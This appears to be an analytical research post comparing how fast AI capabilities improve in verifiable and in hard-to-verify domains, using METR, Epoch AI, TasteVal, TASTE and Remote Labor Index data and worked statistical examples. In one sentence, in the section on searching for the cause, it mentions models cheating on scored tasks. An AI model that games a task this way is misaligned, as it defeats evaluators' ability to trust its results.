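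Better harnesses may also explain part of the gap, because Greenblatt used a custom system to coordinate the agents. Greenblatt thinks such a system would somewhat improve results on METR's tasks, but that most of the gap comes from the tasks themselves.

OpenAI's figures provide a rough check on the estimate for company tasks. They imply that the 50% horizon for its researchers' work was about a fourteenth of Opus 4.6's 12 hours in March 2026. By October, it was about an eighteenth of the working week that the best models managed on METR's new tasks. The gap looks much larger than Greenblatt's factor of 2 or 3, but it widened only a little. However, the models and task sets differ, and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

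Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues tested models on five real issues from METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. If OpenAI measures its tasks by how quickly its own staff work, while METR mostly times people who are new to a task, the same model could have a horizon many times shorter on OpenAI's tasks even if it performed equally well. As long as the ratio between the two groups' times stayed constant, this would affect the level of the horizon but not its rate of improvement.

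### A search for the cause

One researcher used METR's task data and transcripts to look for the properties that make AI unexpectedly good or bad at a task. GPT-5.4 explored each task with the tools an agent would have, then rated it on about 25 properties. These included whether the agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task resembled typical training tasks, and whether it needed new ideas. The researcher compared the ratings with how much better or worse four recent models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6), had done than expected from task length.

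The search found almost nothing. The three properties the researcher had registered in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect pointed in the wrong direction. One of these properties, which combined an easy way to check progress with no need for new ideas, was close to Greenblatt's description. Among the other properties, only one, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

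This seems to conflict with the 8.1-point penalty that Kwa and colleagues found, but their analysis differed in several ways. They added up 16 properties, which can reveal a pattern too weak to see in any one of them. They also used people rather than an AI model to do the rating, and they studied older models. Newer models may cope better with mess, which would narrow the gap between tidy and messy tasks, but comparing two such different analyses can't establish that.

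The researcher still believes that AI performance is uneven and suspects that METR's tasks are too similar to reveal why. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The scores also contain errors unrelated to difficulty, because a model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. The null result is therefore weak evidence against Greenblatt's explanation, which is about differences across a much wider range of work.

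## Domain scores built from many benchmarks

Any single set of tasks covers only a small part of what AI can do, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per domain. It publishes these scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. Two steps in the calculation remove most of any difference in rate of improvement between domains, so the scores are poorly suited to comparing those rates.

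### Joining benchmarks through shared models

The domain scores are versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index joins 41 benchmarks wherever models have taken more than one of them, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose that A is an older benchmark, B is a newer and harder one, and both have a discrimination of 1:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated ability |
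|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 50% | 4 |

If we set A's difficulty to 0, the old model's ability is also 0, because it scores 50% on A. The middle model scores 88% on A, so its ability is 2. It scores 12% on B, so B's difficulty is 4. The new model scores 50% on B, so its ability is also 4. In practice, we must also estimate each benchmark's discrimination, which takes more shared models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

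The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. It also noted that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 4.3 months, which matches the 131-day doubling time METR estimated in January 2026.

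*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) introduced a version of the ECI that gives a range of plausible values for each model. This version counts a score of 100% as 99.9% because the new formula can't handle perfect scores. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises this step, which matters most for benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved.

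### How slow progress becomes low discrimination

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, gave each model a single ability for simplicity. They acknowledge that one model may be better at coding and another at understanding images. The assumption also hides differences in how fast models improve across domains.

Suppose that the general ability $\theta$ follows progress in verifiable domains, which supply many of the benchmarks, and that ability in a hard-to-verify domain U rises half as fast, so that $\theta_U = \theta/2$. If U's benchmark has discrimination $\alpha$ and difficulty $D$, the log-odds of success are

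$$\alpha\left(\frac{\theta}{2} - D\right) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(\theta - 2D)$$

The left side describes slow progress on an ordinary benchmark, and the right side describes progress at the general rate on a benchmark with half the discrimination and twice the difficulty. Both predict the same scores, which is the identification problem from the growth-curve model. The index can only represent the right side, because it has no separate ability for U.

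To calculate a domain score, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and discriminations from the general index and estimates each model's ability again, using only that domain's benchmarks. This carries the mistake over. In the next table, general ability rises by 1 a year, and U's benchmark has a true discrimination and difficulty of 1, which the index records as 0.5 and 2:

| Year | General ability | True ability in U | Score on U's benchmark | Ability in U, as re-estimated |
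|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 73% | 4 |

The re-estimated ability rises twice as fast as the true one and keeps pace with general ability.

Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, are equally difficult but have discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. WeirdML's lower discrimination could mean that it contains a wider mix of easy and hard problems, or that models are improving more slowly at the skills it requires.

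A good fit doesn't show that all domains improve at the same rate either. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that a single ability explained most of the variation, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81. In the invented example, a single ability fits the scores perfectly even though U improves at half the general rate.

### Fixing the same two models in every domain

Epoch AI then rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as in the general index. This would remove rate differences even if the earlier step had preserved them. If $\theta_d$ is a model's raw ability in domain $d$, its published score is

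$$130 + 20 \times \frac{\theta_d - \theta_{d,\text{Sonnet}}}{\theta_{d,\text{GPT-5}} - \theta_{d,\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Suppose that an anchor has put raw abilities in V and U on a common scale, and that between these two models ability rose by 2.0 units in V and 0.5 in U. One raw unit is then worth 10 points in V and 40 in U. The last two rows show alternative results for a later model:

| Model | Raw ability in V | Raw ability in U | V score | U score |
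|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Later model, if both rates continue | 4.0 | 1.0 | 170 | 170 |
| Later model, if U's rate doubles | 4.0 | 1.5 | 170 | 190 |

V improves four times as fast as U, but their published scores are identical until U's rate changes. If U's rate doubles, its score rises twice as fast as V's, even though U is still improving only half as fast in raw units. Each domain's score measures its progress relative to its own progress between the releases of the two fixed models, in June 2024 and August 2025. The scores can therefore show that one domain has sped up more than another, but not which is improving faster.

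The choice of fixed models matters too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a pattern, of borderline statistical significance, that remains in benchmark scores after accounting for general ability. It separates models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and some advanced mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five models furthest towards the agentic end, and GPT-5 is among the five furthest towards the other.

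The jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 therefore probably overstates general progress in mathematics. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.2 units below the mathematics trend and GPT-5 was 0.2 above it, a true gain of 2.0 units would appear as 2.4. Each later unit would then count for 8.3 points instead of 10, and later progress in mathematics would look 17% slower than it was.

The human anchor described earlier, which fixes novices and experts instead, would preserve differences in rate if the same assumption about the gap between those two groups holds.

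### What the domain scores can show

Domain scores are still useful for finding models that are unusually good in a particular domain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Barry and Lee (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower on the general index but three points higher in software engineering. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry had reported in May 2026 that most generations of Claude models did better in software, and worse in mathematics, than their general scores would predict.

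The scores can also measure how many months one group of models lags behind another within one domain. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best model whose weights anyone can download, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This comparison doesn't require scores from different domains to share a common unit.

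However, none of the three domains is hard to verify. Even in cybersecurity, most exercises ask the model to find a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check. Even if the scores shared a common unit, they would only let us compare verifiable domains with one another.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, one research group extended the index to score every model on four separate abilities. The group also wanted to include people, who don't fit on a single scale with AI. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

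Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and guessing aside, the log-odds of success are

$$w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3 + w_4\theta_4 - d$$

where $d$ sets the benchmark's difficulty. A model can make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in another. The calculation finds the weights from the scores, and the group then named each ability, or axis, after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

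| Axis | Main benchmarks | Best models compared with people in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence (abstract puzzles) | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people and close to skilled generalists |
| Agentic Capabilities (long tasks) | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
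| Legacy QA (older question-and-answer tests) | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Unknown, as nobody has run its main benchmarks on frontier models |

A calculation with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a calculation with one. But the average test-taker had only about six scores, so 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

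The group therefore added two assumptions. The first is that domain experts score at least as high as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee at least as high as its own members. The second is that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the last, and by more if more time has passed. The estimates can depart from the second assumption if the data contradict it, but not from the first. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

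The assumption about families is convenient, but it complicates a study of rates because, when a new model has few scores on an axis, part of its estimated progress comes from the assumption that it would improve. The group left Legacy QA out of its forecasts because the assumptions largely determined recent models' estimated positions on that axis.

On the other axes, the group extended the best models' recent trend to estimate when they would reach each level of human performance. Progress showed no sign of slowing, and on the agentic axis it seemed to be speeding up. On that axis, models would match a committee of domain experts by mid-2027. On the puzzle axis, they would match a domain expert by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. Since a committee is at least as good as its members, models would go from skilled generalist to domain expert in less than a year on both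 axes, so the two rates look similar when measured against human performance.

That comparison is fragile because the human levels come mostly from other tests. The data include no domain experts' scores on the three puzzle benchmarks that define the first axis, and no human scores on the three that define the agentic axis. Four of the ten runs also produced a second solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, people are 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, on average, and 0.7 higher on the puzzle axis. The best models would then soon pass every human group at agentic work but remain below average people at puzzles. A run's solution can depend on its starting point, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean the first solution is 60% likely to be right.

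None of the four axes separates verifiable from hard-to-verify work. The agentic axis combines SWE-Bench Pro, which runs tests on code, with the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge finished freelance projects. If AI improved faster on one of these benchmarks than on the other, the difference would fall within one axis, and the calculation could again record it as different weights.

### Trends from individual questions

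*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study, used results on individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Its main subject is whether records of how models solved easy tasks can predict their ability on harder ones. To test this, the researchers estimated the ability of 48 models in up to four domains. The table gives the median for each period, normally of eight models:

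| Period | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −1.8 | −3.0 | | |
| Early 2024 | −0.6 | −1.8 | | |
| Late 2024 | −0.3 | −1.3 | | |
| Early 2025 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Late 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

From early 2025 to early 2026, the median rose by 2.5 units in coding, 1.4 in mathematics and cybersecurity, and 1.1 in science. But the researchers fitted each domain separately, so a unit of coding ability needn't equal a unit of science ability. We could instead measure progress relative to the spread among the eight models from late 2025. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.84 units in coding but only 0.37 in cybersecurity. On this scale, cybersecurity improved fastest, by 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 in coding, 2.5 in mathematics and 2.3 in science. This comparison assumes that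 the eight models really differ by the same amount in every domain, which nobody has shown.

Whether progress in a domain sped up or slowed down doesn't depend on the unit of its scores. In both science and mathematics, the gain from late 2024 to early 2025, when reasoning models entered the sample, was more than double the gain in the previous half-year. The coding and cybersecurity data start too late for the same comparison.

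These medians don't track the best available AI because the researchers chose models with a wide range of ability in each period, and used only open-weight ones from 2025. All four domains are also verifiable, so the study can't compare them with judgement-heavy work.

One of the paper's main results is relevant to hard-to-verify work. The researchers had AI judges compare pairs of correct solutions and say which came from the more capable model. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, more than the median rose in that half-year. If judges of essays or research plans make the same kind of mistake when a new type of model appears, a real jump in a hard-to-verify domain might not show up in its scores.

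### Why high correlations don't show equal rates

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. These correlations don't measure how quickly scores rise, so they don't establish that AI improves at about the same rate in every domain.

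But a correlation doesn't measure how much either domain's scores improve. If every new model gains 10 units in V and 1 in U, the models rank in the same order in both domains and the correlation is 1. Multiplying either domain's scores by a positive constant wouldn't change the correlation.

The correlation also depends heavily on the period the data cover. Suppose that ability rises by 1 unit a year in V, and that individual models depart from the trend in each domain by a typical 0.3 units, with no connection between the two domains. With evenly spread releases, the ordinary correlation between V and U is:

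| Years covered | U improves as fast as V | U improves half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Four years of data with unequal rates give a higher correlation than two years with equal rates. All these correlations come from the passage of time, since being unusually good at V does not predict a model's ability in U in this example. Epoch AI gives a real example in METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

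Correlations don't explain why scores rise together either. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the skills are separate, and developers have to work on each of them.

In the contingent world, progress on hard-to-check work depends on whether developers can train for it, so it could easily fall behind. Rates could also differ in the deep world, because a rise in the shared ability could improve judgement half as much as coding. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

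## Research judgement

Researchers who think AI improves more slowly at hard-to-verify work often point to research judgement, or "taste". Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in March 2026, used "taste" to mean the ability to make good calls when the right choice isn't obvious. Greenblatt thought models had the worst taste in domains where reinforcement learning is difficult, and that their taste was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents. Poor judgement was also the biggest obstacle when Greenblatt tried to automate small AI safety projects. The models made questionable choices or mistook poor results for good ones, and Greenblatt often compensated by having them do extra work of little value.

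These are one person's impressions, but Greenblatt also proposed a cause. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, then train it with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt suspects that judgement comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that it doesn't transfer well between domains. If so, judgement outside the domains that developers train on heavily would improve only as fast as pretraining, which Greenblatt guessed was 2 to 3 times slower than AI progress overall. If general skill doubled every four months on some scale, judgement there would double every 8 to 12 months.

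### Pretraining before and after February 2026

Eight months later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, it starts from the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

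$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

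*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Greenblatt's premise fits the earlier period well. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, as much as the first line predicts for three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. But the premise stopped being true at about the time Greenblatt published it. Greenblatt had allowed for this, writing that pretraining might be especially fast in 2026 and that judgement might then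 improve rapidly too.

The acceleration may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. On this account, two years of research improvements reached its models at once in about March 2026, and larger training runs followed. The fast rate would end once OpenAI had caught up, and any resulting gain in judgement would be closer to a one-off jump.

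The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so loss on it may be a poor guide to how well models predict other text, such as a discussion of which research question matters. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures aren't adjusted for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell faster in 2026.

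Faster pretraining progress hasn't clearly sped up AI progress overall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend, while two measures of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If overall progress kept its pace while pretraining progress became seven times as fast, pretraining progress would have gone from 2–3 times slower than overall progress to about 2.3–3.5 times faster. This assumes that equal falls in loss represent equal progress, which may be wrong.

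Loss also leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Comparing these two models would be a good test of Greenblatt's explanation. If judgement comes mostly from pretraining, o3 should be only slightly better than GPT-4o at judgement tasks unlike those used in its reinforcement learning.

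### TasteVal: how much computing power a good result takes

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research judgement, the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Each of its eight AI research tasks has a fixed problem. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model's own programming skill matters less. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a processor used for AI) or 120 hours of real time.

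The score is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that matches an expert's result with half the experimental computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

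Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). METR estimated in January 2026 that software time horizons had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023, so until the end of 2025 the multiplier for experimental judgement took about three times as long to double. Greenblatt's impression of slow progress was therefore reasonable in March 2026. A doubling of efficiency may not represent as much progress as a doubling of time horizon, but the finding that progress on TasteVal sped up doesn't depend on that comparison.

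Greenblatt also wrote in March that, at the rate of progress then, AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as top human experts. If the multiplier doubled every three months to reach 2.3, it was about 0.3 nine months earlier. At the old rate, models would have needed about two more years to get from 0.3 to 1. Opus 5.5 passed 1 within seven months of Greenblatt's post, although the recruited experts may not be as good as those Greenblatt had in mind.

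The speed-up disappears on another scale, however. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the final result of each run instead of its efficiency, they found no break in the trend, and performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that an expert makes fast progress at first and slower progress later, while each model needs the full 40 hours to reach its final score:

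| Final score | Hours an expert needs to reach it | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 85 | 40 | 1 |

If new models gain a steady 5 points every six months, the multiplier takes 24 months to double the first time, 12 months the second time and 6 months the third. Later points are harder for the expert to earn, so each one is worth more computing. The multiplier is the better unit for estimating how far AI judgement stretches a laboratory's processors, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying skill began to improve faster.

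The timing loosely fits Greenblatt's explanation, since the faster trend in efficiency began two months before the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But the best model came from Anthropic, and reinforcement learning could also explain the faster trend. TasteVal's tasks have measurable results, so developers can train models on similar ones, and under Greenblatt's account judgement could improve quickly with such training.

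### TASTE: agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task that is much harder to verify. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as what research would help when defences pass every benchmark but fail in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

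At first, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for judgements that the scorer marked as strongly confident. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

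The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so this result seems to be evidence against the idea that better pretraining improves judgement.

But the benchmark is too small to support that conclusion. For a model that gets 60% of 92 independent pairs right, the standard error is

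$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a newer model at 50% isn't clearly worse than Fable 5. The real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times.

Picking out the best of many models adds to the problem. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all of them had chosen at random, we would expect the highest score to be about 60% and the lowest about 40%, which is almost the same as the observed range. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. However, both comparisons use the same pairs, so they don't independently confirm the result.

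TASTE can show a gap in level, because 60% agreement is about 2.5 standard errors below the human figure of 77%. It is much less informative about rate. If the 19 models came out evenly over ten months, the standard error of the yearly change in agreement would be about 5 points. The trend would then have to be about 14 points a year, half the distance from chance to human agreement, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A rise as fast as the 28 points a year in METR's test-graded pull requests would probably have been visible, but the data could not distinguish slow progress from no progress. Reducing each model's standard error to 2 points would take about 600 independent pairs.

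Scores near chance also measure progress in ability poorly. When a question has two options, a model that is far too weak for the task still gets half the answers right by guessing, so it can improve a good deal before its score moves.

### A misread instruction

Some of the models' errors come from how they understood the task. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But when both proposals in a pair were written in response to the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on the fit with that question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' agreement by 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

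Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the same-question pairs right. A model can therefore score below chance by consistently applying the wrong standard, even if its judgement is no worse than random guessing. If newer models follow the given question more closely, their TASTE scores could fall while their judgement improves.

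The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote many candidates and graded them in several rounds to select the best. This selection may have removed many of the differences that models can recognise between proposals. Human researchers did not make the selection, so the differences they care about would have been more likely to remain.

### Why the two tests disagree

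TasteVal scores the results of the experiments a model picks, so an unfashionable choice does well if the experiment works. TASTE scores agreement with people, so a model that prefers an unfashionable proposal loses the point even if the proposal would have led to a better paper. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the researchers' discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Doing the research could settle many of these. Another 21% came from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability. No experiment would settle those, and such disagreement limits how high any score can go.

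The two tests also examine different decisions. TasteVal gives the model a problem, and the model can use the results of a failed experiment to choose the next one. In TASTE, the model compares whole projects without ever seeing their results.

Several other tests help separate these two differences. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. It then graded each answer on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Choosing an experiment is close to what TasteVal measures, but LabBench gives little credit for a good choice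 that the laboratory didn't make. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, which lowers the scores by design.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is the reverse case, because its result is measurable but the task requires new ideas. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so the test can measure the level of performance but not the rate of improvement.

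| What the model has to choose | Scored by results | Scored by agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| The next experiment on a given problem | TasteVal: 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | LabBench: 41% of criteria met |
| A research project or a new method | Epoch AI's test: 15% of the human gain | TASTE: 60% agreement, against 77% for people |

Models beat people only where the problem was given and the result was measurable. The four tests also differ in field, scoring and difficulty, so the table can't show how much each factor matters. It does suggest that scoring by agreement isn't the only reason models scored low on TASTE, because they also did badly on Epoch AI's test, which wasn't scored by agreement.

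A comparison within political science gave a similar result. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a different pattern when they had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, there are many good ways to study a question, so a sound approach can differ from the ones researchers published.

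The distinction between choosing experiments and choosing problems matters for forecasts such as ronbodkin's, which assumed that the more easily supervised part of research taste improves six times as fast as the other. TasteVal's efficiency trend supports fast recent progress in choosing experiments. Hall and Myers, Epoch AI and TASTE provide evidence that AI performs at a lower level in choosing problems, but none of them has measured enough comparable models over a long enough period to test the assumed rate.

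## Paid work and forecasts scored against people

Most tests of research judgement are too new or too small to show a trend. Three larger evaluations cover a longer period, and each compares AI with people. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a client would accept an AI agent's work on a freelance project. In GDPval, professionals compare AI work with another professional's without being told which is which. ForecastBench scores predictions once the outcomes are known. In all three, the model has no test or answer key to check against while it works.

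### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D design, architecture, video and audio, and took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5). An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators think that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

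Mazeika and colleagues first tried checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The index therefore relies on evaluators' judgement, though not the hardest kind. It leaves out projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. Evaluators needed only 11 minutes per judgement on average.

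In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher rates for newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and puts the top score at 16.1%.

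### From 6 accepted projects to 38

The successive record scores correspond to 6, 10, 20 and 38 accepted projects out of 240. The last column of the table shows how far a score of 50% would have to rise to gain as much in log-odds:

| Step | Points gained | Log-odds gained | Equivalent rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2.5%) to Claude Opus 4.6 (4.2%) | 1.7 | 0.53 | to 63% |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 (8.3%) | 4.2 | 0.74 | to 68% |
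| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (15.8%) | 7.5 | 0.73 | to 67% |
| Manus to Fable 5 | 13.3 | 1.99 | to 88% |

The first step is small in percentage points, and it consists of only four extra projects, but in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 50% to 63% on a coding benchmark. If we treat the first and last scores as independent, the 95% interval for the whole gain runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 log-odds units. Performance clearly improved, but the speed of improvement is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

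Mazeika and colleagues had a second measure for agents that failed almost every project. Evaluators saw two AI results for the same project and chose the one closer to acceptable. The resulting Elo ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. The 98-point gap means evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, even though both agents failed at least 97% of the projects. Like the 14-item checklist for the debate experiment, this method can detect progress even when the work is still unacceptable.

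### New models in a new set-up

The setup around the models also changed between October and July. The newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because it costs more to run.

The set-up can affect scores a lot at this level. In the original study, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. The gap is 0.7 log-odds units, nearly as large as the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, though it reflects a difference of just two projects. The Center for AI Safety gives no score for an older model in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better tools.

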